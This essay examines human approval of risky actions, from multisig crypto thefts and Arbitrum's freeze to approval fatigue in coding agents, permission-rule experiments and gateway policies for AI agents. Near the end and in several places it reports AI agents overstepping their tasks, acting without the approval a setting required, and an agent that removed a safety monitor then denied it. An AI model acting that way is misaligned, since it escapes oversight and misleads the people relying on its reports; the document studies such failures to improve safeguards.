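Case-by-case approval works only if the approver understands each request and is willing to refuse it. In Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved. Authorised people approved the transactions behind two very large cryptocurrency thefts, and users of coding agents approve nearly every request they see. However, a small group used its discretion to recover about $71 million that Arbitrum's ordinary rules would have left with a thief.

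### Bybit's three signatures

On 21 February 2025 Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether between two accounts. Two other executives also had to sign, because Bybit did not let any one person move this money. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the chief financial officer phoned Zhou half an hour later to say that all the ether was gone. The signatures had given thieves control of the account, and they took about $1.46 billion.

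The signers reviewed the transfer on an outside supplier's web page. The page showed the transfer they expected, but the data they signed had a different effect. They could also have checked the data on a separate hardware device. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, as saying that they signed without verifying the full details on the device.

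*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, is more sympathetic to the signers. It points out that the device displayed the data correctly, but as a string of code that people could not realistically interpret. Newer formats split the data into labelled fields, which helps only a little. The post includes a picture of a device displaying the 54th field of a transaction for its user to verify, with more to follow.

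Both accounts can be right. A signer could have refused to approve anything he couldn't read, but he would have had to refuse legitimate transfers too, because they were just as hard to read.

Requiring three signatures protects a company against one dishonest executive or one stolen key, but much less against a false display if all the signers rely on the same page. Bybit's automated system for detecting suspicious withdrawals did not stop the theft either. A security specialist quoted in Communications of the ACM said such systems look for unusual patterns, and a transaction can appear normal when the attacker has gained access by deception.

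### Drift's advance approvals

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, gave administrative control to a Security Council of five people, any two of whom could act. On 1 April 2026 attackers used approvals from two members to take over the platform and withdraw about $285 million. Drift said the attack did not exploit a vulnerability in its programs or smart contracts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

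The two members had not understood that they were signing away control, and they had signed in advance. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) explains that a standard Solana transaction expires after roughly 90 seconds, but these remained valid until somebody used them. The approval process therefore did not make clear what the transactions would do or when they might do it. The changes took effect as soon as the attackers submitted the transactions, and Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that the money was gone in twelve minutes.

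The low threshold also made the council easier to deceive. Suppose an attacker can approach every member of a group, and each member independently has a 30% chance of being fooled (an invented figure).

| Signatures needed | Chance that the attacker gets enough |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.2% |

On these figures, a council like Drift's is easier to fool than a single administrator, because the attacker can try five people and needs to fool only two. A higher threshold helps a lot, but only if the members judge independently. If they all rely on the same misleading page, an attacker who fools one has probably fooled the rest.

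The law firm Crowell & Moring recommends requiring a majority of signers to approve, giving them independently verified information, and waiting 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. Like a time lock, the wait would give a colleague time to spot the signers' mistake and cancel the change, but Compound's voters had days to examine Proposal 62 and still missed its error.

### Approvals that people can read

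In May 2026 a group of Ethereum developers and security firms launched a standard format for describing transactions in plain language. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing* that many large thefts end with a person confirming something she "cannot meaningfully understand". Under the standard, anyone can contribute descriptions, independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy, and each wallet's developers decide which reviewers to trust.

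A readable description can also be false, which would make a harmful transaction more convincing. The forum post on Bybit proposes that the signer approve the transaction and its description with a single signature. The contract then computes the correct description and rejects the transaction if the signature does not match it. At Bybit, the signers would have seen either a true description and presumably refused to sign, or a false one, in which case the contract would have rejected the transaction.

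This arrangement uses an executable policy to support a human decision. It still depends on developers to write a good description, and a forum participant objected that a short summary cannot capture everything a complicated contract does. It also does not protect someone who has been persuaded to use the wrong contract. But it would relieve signers of a check that hardly any can perform.

### The Arbitrum freeze

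On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service whose tokens represent ether that customers have locked up to help secure Ethereum. Kelp's link to other blockchains accepted any message that a single verifier confirmed, and the verifier confirmed a false one. The thieves moved about 30,766 ether of the proceeds, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a separate network built on Ethereum.

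Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council, and nine members acting together can change the network's core contracts without waiting for a vote. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the Council's own report, describes how it used this power. To move ether out of a thief's account, the Council temporarily added a function to one of those contracts so that it could order a transfer as if it owned the account. It sent the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, then restored the contract's original code. All of this happened in a single transaction, and other users' accounts were unaffected.

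The Council acted with help from law enforcement, which had supplied information about the thief's identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The freeze was complete at 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 20 April, two days after the theft. The Council's post dates it 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had appeared by 12:26 am that day. Travers Smith reports that one member spoke of "countless hours of debates" on technical, practical, ethical and political questions.

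A rule written in advance could not easily have covered the Kelp case. The Council had to decide whether the evidence about the thief was good enough, whether its method was safe for everyone else, and whether it ought to act at all. It had two days to decide because the ether was still in the thief's account. At Drift, where the withdrawals took twelve minutes, the same deliberation would have come too late. Even in the Kelp case, the Council reached only about a quarter of the stolen money.

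### The risk in the Council's power

Most replies to the Council's announcement approved of the freeze, but several objected that the power behind it had no published limits. One, signed by Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the Council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses Arbitrum's link to Ethereum. The Council later removed the function that allowed this, but nine members could add it again for any purpose. Others asked who may request such an action and what evidence the Council needs. Another participant praised the Council for acting "within a narrow scope", which fairly describes the freeze, but the Council's powers are broader.

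An attacker could also capture such a power, as happened at Drift less than three weeks earlier. Arbitrum's threshold of nine of twelve is much safer than two of five, though the 0.2% in the table would be too optimistic if the members shared a source of error. In April, Arbitrum's contributors prepared the transaction and the Council verified it before signing. The safety of that procedure depends on how many members can check such a transaction themselves.

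Honest members can make mistakes too. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen money to the wrong account, leading a council to take an innocent person's property. In the Kelp case the Council reduced this risk by locking up the ether and leaving others to decide who should have it. In May 91% of the votes cast in Arbitrum's governance favoured sending the ether to a relief fund, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether as North Korean property, arguing that North Korean hackers had stolen it. The Defiant reports that a court preserved the governance process for releasing the ether but left that claim unresolved.

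The freeze also set a precedent. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that in early November the Council recovered about $30 million linked to a theft from the exchange Binance, which revived the complaints about centralised power. The theft itself was much larger, and *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* (DL News) describes an order from Abu Dhabi's courts that covers more than 200 times as much as the Council recovered. As victims come to expect help from the Council, its members will have to explain their refusals.

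### What Android users noticed

Security councils make few decisions and can take advice. Most people, however, encounter runtime approval as a permission prompt that interrupts what they are doing. Researchers studied these prompts on phones long before AI agents used them.

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

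These users had little reason to study the list, because they had to accept every permission or do without the app. Wijesekera and colleagues, in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), found that people did care once they learned what apps were doing. The researchers recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used their permissions, then interviewed the owners. At least 80% of the participants would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. In 2015 Google changed Android so that apps ask for sensitive permissions one at a time, while running, and users can refuse one and keep the app.

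A coding agent already asks for approval when it is about to act, and each prompt covers one action. But its prompts are far more frequent than Android's, and the people answering them are often programmers who can read the command. The Android results are therefore a reason to test whether people read permission requests, but they do not predict how many of an agent's dangerous commands a programmer would miss.

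### Approval rates for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue, although it adds that most of the commands are probably safe.

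The approval rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Requests approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |

The reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careless one approves nine dangerous commands. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

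Figures from OpenAI suggest that most requests really are harmless. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical batch of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. A second model reviewed those 720 and approved 713, or 99%. Fatigue cannot explain that rate, because the reviewer was a model. But in a separate test with invented examples of an agent overstepping its task, the reviewer missed about 10% of the cases, so some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes.

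Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. This shows that they read some of what they are asked to approve, although the comparison is loose because a user may reject a safe plan when she wants a different design.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

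The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than requiring the reviewer's approval alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main cause of the misses, because more than four in five testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have worried because the test environment contained none of their own code or data. A programmer whose company's database is at risk might do better.

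Anthropic published these results while promoting its automated reviewer. The test used dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the reviewer blocks harmless ones. In an earlier article, the company put that rate at 0.4% for its employees' ordinary work.

Anthropic's data from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions, so a gap could arise just because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one group than in the other.

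### How prompts lead to broad permissions

Frequent prompts can weaken security even if a user reads every one, because she may look for a way to stop them. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command that starts with "python".

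A user who writes such a rule replaces runtime approval with an excess permission. She probably writes it in the middle of a task to get rid of an interruption, but it stays in force for later tasks. A product that asks about every action may therefore end up with less human review than one that asks about a few. Designers comparing human approval with fixed rules should count these user-written rules among the effects of asking too often.

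### When a person's judgement helps

A person can add most when she has information that the software lacks. In its earlier article, Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. It usually recognised the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), for example, has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The obvious way to find out what she meant is to ask her. Anthropic accordingly says that its reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

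An approver's knowledge is useful only if she can see what the action would do. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account. The automated reviewer caught this. A person who saw only the role's technical name might have missed the mismatch, but it would have been plain if the prompt had described the role as able to change or delete anything in the account. As in the case of the agent that mistook a live database for a test one, the system should provide that description, not the agent.

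The requests also have to be few enough for the user to consider each one. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, checking the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take four hours. The automated reviewer refused seven of them. Codex found another way forward in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, which would take her one minute to check. But she never sees a dangerous request that the reviewer approves by mistake. The low catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions also suggests that reducing the number of prompts will not help much if people still cannot tell what a command does.

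Some decisions need more than 20 seconds. The Arbitrum Council could take advice and argue for two days, while a programmer facing an approval prompt has an unfinished task waiting. A system can give people time to check an irreversible action, such as deleting a backup, by holding it until they have done so. This suits actions that are seldom urgent. A delay on stopping an agent would let harm continue, as Compound's delay did by holding up its repair.

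Finally, the person approving must be able to refuse a step without giving up the whole task. Early Android users could not refuse a permission without giving up the app, and most of them ignored the permission list. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received. An agent that can do this makes it easier for a person to refuse a risky step, because the work can still get done.

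## Studies of permission rules for AI agents

Yan's August 2026 experiment compared standing rules with approval prompts. All participants supervised the same simulated agent, and only the permission system differed. People who wrote standing rules beforehand stopped less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Most of the standing rules required the agent to ask first, and the people who wrote them usually said yes when it did.

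### One day, three permission systems

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day that included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the trip arrangements. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's task and seven were overreach.

| Category | Required by the task | Overreach |
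|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book a $35 airport ride | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Send or publish information | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Delete something | Bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
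| Access private information | none | Read bank transactions; read private messages |
| None of these | Five actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar | none |

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. A second group of 44 had automated review. A model had judged each action before the study, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. The remaining 35 people chose a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of the first four categories before the day began. Actions outside those categories ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

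| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The estimated gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

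Standing rules led to far fewer prompts than approving every action, but did not reliably save time. Yan expects them to save more time with longer use, since people write their rules once but would otherwise answer prompts every day.

The result for automated review is weak evidence of how well the model spots overreach. The model referred all seven overreaches to the participant, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. If the system had refused whatever the model referred, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

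### How "ask" became "yes"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. Under these rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreaches and approved 133 of them (67%). Only 15 overreaches ran automatically under "allow" rules. The protection was therefore weak mainly because people approved overreaches when prompted during the day.

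The approval rate was higher in this group for every one of the seven actions.

| Overreach | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules, when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
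| Buy a lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The call to the airport is a doubtful example of overreach, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to make it. Without it, the blocking rates rise to about 68%, 60% and 45%, and the standing rules still have the lowest rate.

Yan's data can't show why people with standing rules approved so much. Writing the rules may have reassured them that they had already dealt with the risk. Selection may also have contributed, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those prompts would have gone to more trusting people. But this selection can't explain the group's low overall blocking rate, which includes the overreaches that "never" rules stopped.

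For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaches and no required action, yet 23 people chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they did not know what the assistant would request, but it protected them only if they were prepared to refuse later.

Participants often approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, they had considered short examples, such as an assistant reading private messages without being asked to, and said whether the assistant should go ahead. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example, then wrote an "ask" rule for the category and later got a prompt for the corresponding action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

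People in all three groups reported a high degree of control. A company that judged its permission system by asking users whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in protection.

### Rules that settled the matter

The 26 "allow" or "never" rules applied to 46 overreaches and blocked 31 of them (67%). Under the "ask" rules, people blocked 66 of 199 (33%). Participants chose their own rules, and cautious people may have chosen differently from trusting ones, so the type of rule may not explain the difference.

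Suppose ten cautious people would refuse every overreach if asked, and ten trusting people would approve every one. If the cautious people write "never" rules and the trusting people write "ask" rules, the "never" rules block every overreach and the "ask" rules block none. Yet each person would have gotten the same result with the other rule. To measure the rules' own effect, a researcher would have to assign them at random.

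Yan's counts also show what the firm rules cost.

| Rules | Number of rules | Overreaches blocked | Required actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" for private information | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| "Never" for spending, sending or deleting | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| "Allow" in any category | 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

The "never" rules for private information worked perfectly because the task did not require the assistant to read any. In the other categories, the rules blocked as many required actions as overreaches. Someone who told the assistant never to spend money avoided the insurance and the lounge pass but had no ride to the airport, because the rule itself was wrong and not because of a coding error.

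### How far the result carries

Yan worked alone. The experiment was a simulation that took participants about 11 minutes, and none of them could lose money or files. People might refuse more requests when their own bank account is at stake, or approve more after months of harmless prompts.

Assignment to the groups was also not fully random. Yan first assigned people to all three groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group only, because it had fewer participants. The result was similar among the initial recruits, though only 16 of them had standing rules. In that sample, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approval of every action did, so the later recruitment does not explain the finding.

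A more serious difficulty is that Yan labelled any action beyond the original task as overreach, even if the participant wanted it. A traveller who agrees to "Add $12 travel insurance" may have accepted a useful suggestion. The experiment therefore measures how well each system kept the assistant to its original task rather than how well it protected people from harm.

The three systems also differed in several ways at once. The standing rules had only four broad categories, and narrower ones might have led fewer people to choose "ask". The results therefore apply more to this kind of rule than to rules in general.

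### Deciding which rule applies

Yan assigned each action in the experiment to a category by hand. A real product has to categorize the actions of any tool an agent might use, and a tool's technical name may not show that it can delete files or spend money. Yan therefore built a classifier that uses a language model to classify the actions a tool can take, based on its name, description and expected inputs.

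Three people independently labelled 120 tools. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100, where it matched the people's main label 90% of the time and their complete set of labels 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed.

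These error rates come from a set of tools that Yan deliberately filled with ambiguous and high-stakes cases, so they probably overstate the errors in ordinary use. Even so, a "never" rule that misses one tool in seven is a weak guarantee. The user would believe she had forbidden deletion while a tool that deletes files remained available under another label.

Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools only slightly, from 14% to 11%, and raised the rate of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model reported low confidence for only three of the 120 tools, so it was confident in most of its mistakes.

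The model was also inconsistent when Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools. Five received varying action labels, while ten clear tools received the same labels every time. The classifier labels each tool only once, from its general description, so a database tool that can read or erase records gets the same labels whichever the agent is about to do. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

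Someone could check each tool's labels by hand before an agent uses it, as Yan did for the experiment. That would remove many of these errors for a fixed set of tools, but an agent may find new tools during a task.

### Twenty-one proposals

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that were meant to let users set more precise rules, and compared how each one handles three stages.

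In the first stage, specification, a user states what she wants. Some systems accept ordinary language, while others offer a fixed menu such as "always", "once" and "never", a form for building structured rules, or a programming language. The second stage, derivation, turns her statement into the policy that the software will use. Her statement may already be that policy, or a program may translate it by a fixed method. In other systems, a language model translates her statement, or predicts a policy from her request without asking her to state one. In the last stage, enforcement, ordinary software can compare each action with the policy, a model can judge whether the action complies, or the system can ask the user.

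A traveller might write, "Share my passport number only with people who are booking my trip." Ordinary software can't apply that sentence directly, but a model could derive a list of approved companies from it, and the software could then block any message that would send the number to anyone else. The software would block these messages reliably, but the traveller would depend on the model to list the right companies.

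Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in these systems. Twelve kept the user's effort low. Eleven had a formal specification, meaning one with an exact mathematical or logical structure. Twelve had deterministic enforcement, which does not depend on a model's judgement. They conclude that no system fully achieved all three. AC4A and Prudentia came closest, but AC4A's specification lacked a concrete formal basis, and Prudentia asked the user for too many decisions. Another system, FORGE, appears in their lists for all three qualities, so the conclusion may be slightly too strong.

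The three qualities are hard to combine because a precise rule requires decisions from the user. The traveller must decide whether booking her trip includes a hotel, and whether an airline may pass her number to a partner. A system can ask her, which takes effort, or let a model guess, which can put an error into the policy before any formal check begins. Such errors occurred in the AutoCedar experiment even with a reviewer approving the requirements. Michael and Roesner, however, consider the combination technically achievable, since many systems already have two of the three qualities.

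A formal specification does not guarantee correct enforcement either. None of the 21 projects had proved that its enforcement software was correct. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because this software is a small part of an agent, and once it is proved correct, the rest of the agent can be less trustworthy.

Most of the systems also made it hard to correct a permission later. Only six clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those made her wait until the next session. Two others learned new rules from a user's answers to prompts but gave her no way to undo them. If the traveller once let an agency have her passport number for an urgent booking, such a system could treat her answer as permission for the next trip.

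### Permissions in five commercial agents

The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 did better on this point, since most let users change their permissions. But a setting did not always mean what it appeared to mean.

Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. In one test, it created a draft email and marked the request as not needing approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. The user had asked to approve such actions, and could have prevented the exception only by blocking the tool. The inference may have been sensible in this case, since a draft does no harm until someone sends it.

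Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept a folder permission for as long as the session existed. The researchers found no way to withdraw the permission within the app. A new session started without it, but reopening the old session restored it.

OpenAI's products handled permissions differently. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no option to approve in advance. The researchers could not set permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so. Codex had an explicit switch for automated review, which was off by default. The switch applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not have automated review for reading files while approving each email herself.

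Two researchers made these findings by using the products as customers would, without access to the companies' code. The findings are good evidence that the gaps existed at the time, but the products change often, and some of the settings may be different now.

### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Companies that build their own agents can buy a stricter system. AWS began offering Policy in AgentCore, its service for running agents, to all customers in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a security team can write rules about which tools an agent may use without changing the agent's code. The rules are written in Cedar, so software can analyse them mathematically before anyone relies on them.

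The check takes place at a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model can't affect the outside world by itself, because other software has to carry out the tool calls it proposes. AWS applies the rules to those calls at the gateway and treats the model as untrusted, since a model that has made a bad plan can't be relied on to stop itself. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, a gateway rule applies regardless of what the model has concluded.

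A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools are available, and the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse.
2. The agent calls one of the remaining tools and supplies inputs, such as an order number and an amount to refund.
3. The gateway compares the caller's identity, the tool and the inputs with the rules. It refuses the call unless a rule permits it and no rule forbids it.
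4. If the rules allow the call, the gateway passes it to the tool.

An administrator can describe a rule in plain language and have a model write it in Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and looks for likely mistakes, such as a condition nobody could meet. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, because the writer used "and" instead of "or". AWS says this process makes the rules significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

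The checks don't catch every mismatch between a requirement and its rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". The Cedar rule below that description permits amounts less than 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. The checks would not flag this rule because it is neither impossible to satisfy nor always true.

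According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can refer to the caller's identity (including login details such as a role), the tool being called and the inputs to that call. An example on AWS's blog also uses the current time. *Schema constraints* lists no field for the purpose of the task, the conversation that led to the call or the agent's earlier actions.

| Request | Rule's decision | What the shop would want |
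|---|---|---|
| $400 for an item the customer returned | allow | allow |
| $400 because the agent mistook a complaint for a return | allow | refuse |
| $400 again for the same returned item | allow | refuse |
| $500 for an item the customer returned | refuse | allow |
| $5,000 for a $50 item | refuse | refuse |

The gateway rule, which limits each refund to $500, has the substantial benefit of preventing the largest mistake. However, it cannot distinguish a refund the shop owes from one it does not, because the two requests look the same at the gateway. The refund software may reject a duplicate by checking its own records, but the gateway rule has no record of the first refund. The rule also does not cap the total amount refunded.

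Some of the inputs come from the agent. AWS notes that a model can't alter a customer tier taken from the login, whereas the order quantity and product type come from the model's request. The gateway can refuse a disallowed value, but it can't check whether an allowed value is true. If a rule denies discounts on limited-edition products and the agent wrongly describes one as ordinary stock, the gateway will allow the discount. A rule about test databases could have failed in the same way in the July deletion.

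The gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent that finds an access key in a company's code, as PocketOS's agent reportedly did, could use it to reach a database without going through the gateway, unless something else restricts the agent's network access.

AWS says that human approval will always have a role in critical operations, but warns that relying on it as the main control leads to approval fatigue. AWS is a vendor describing its own product, and it has not published data comparing how often losses occur at companies that use the gateway and at companies that rely on human approval.

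### Rules written for a single task

Yan's participants could not write a good broad rule for spending because a broad rule has to suit every task. A spending limit would not have helped either, because the overreaches cost less than the required purchase.

| Rule | Ride, $35 (required) | Insurance, $12 (overreach) | Lounge pass, $25 (overreach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never spend money | refuse | refuse | refuse |
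| Spend up to $40 on any item | allow | allow | allow |
| Buy one airport ride for up to $40 | allow | refuse | refuse |

The last rule is correct for this task but useless for almost any other. Hardly anyone would write such rules by hand for each task, so several research systems generate them from the user's request. Zhou and Zhang describe several of these systems. Conseca derives rules for a task using only information that its designers have marked as trusted. DRIFT lists the tool calls it expects, with limits on their inputs, and can revise the list during the task. MiniScope selects permissions to cover the agent's plan, while Progent requires approval before its rules can expand.

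Generated rules only partly solve the problem of a model having to interpret what a user has permitted. If a user says "make my trip go smoothly", a model still has to decide whether that includes a lounge pass. But it decides once, before the agent starts looking for things to buy, and the user can read the resulting rule. Ordinary software can then enforce it. Yan did not test such rules, so it is not known whether people would check them more carefully than they checked the prompts.

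The agent's plan also changes as it works. If the rules permit only what the first plan needed, the agent will have to stop when it finds that the usual taxi company is closed. If the agent can widen the rules by itself, they no longer limit it. Progent avoids this by requiring approval to widen the rules, but this brings back prompts that the user may approve without much thought.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing the number of such requests by having the agent first look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. They write the condition as

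π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

where g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that would achieve it to an acceptable standard q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set already granted. In their example of the two report plans, if the agent has no permission to send data to an outside service, only the local plan satisfies the condition. The agent should therefore choose it without asking anyone for more access. MiniScope starts from a single plan, so it would not make this comparison.

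If no adequate plan fits, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. Sometimes it has to explore before it can tell which of these is needed. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose giving it limited access to explore first, then having it ask for approval of any further access once it knows what the task requires. This should make the request easier to judge, because the agent can state what the extra permission is for and whether it has found an alternative. Their survey compares how such systems work but does not measure how often the generated rules are right.

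### The case for judgement

OpenAI has argued that rules and instructions will always leave some cases open, and that a capable model should be able to handle those cases. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can exercise "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while remaining under human oversight.

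Hart and the economists of incomplete contracts made a similar argument about human rules. Suppose a user permits one airport ride for up to $40, and early in the morning the only car available costs $45. The rule blocks the ride, and she misses a flight worth far more than $5 to her. A person arranging the ride would know that she set the limit to avoid overpaying and would not want it to make her miss the flight.

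*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that criticises two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally and "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that nobody fully anticipated. The other privately decides what someone "really" wants and replaces her judgement with its own. Under the Spec, a model should instead consider how the user might respond to information she has overlooked and raise it with her, without treating its prediction as a decision she has already made.

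In the example, the model should tell the traveller about the $45 car and ask whether to book it, which works if she is awake. If she doesn't answer, the Spec's principle and her spending limit both weigh against booking, and she misses the flight. She could have avoided this by giving the agent some discretion beforehand, such as permission to exceed the limit by $10 if it can't reach her. But that would be another rule written in advance, and she would have had to foresee the situation.

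Yan's results matter here because this approach relies on the user's answer. The reviewing model in the experiment correctly referred all seven overreaches to a person, roughly as the Spec would have a model do with an action the user has not requested. People then approved them 46% of the time. If they understood and wanted what they approved, the system worked well. If they were merely being agreeable, a model that judged better when to ask would not have protected them.

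The larger difficulty is that the Spec takes effect through training and is not enforced like a permission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so that they give little guidance in difficult cases. Judgement would be most useful in those cases, and the model's behaviour would be hardest for a user to predict.

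AWS's advice to treat the model as untrusted can be combined with relying on the model's judgement. For example, a gateway rule can cap refunds at $500 while the model judges whether a particular customer is owed one. The cap limits the damage if the model judges badly, and the model can consider the purpose of a refund, which the rule can't assess.

The approaches conflict when the model concludes that the right action is outside its permissions, as with the $45 car. Mowshowitz writes that the revised Spec prohibits the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. This rule is also an instruction, which a model may not always follow even after training. Constantin reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.
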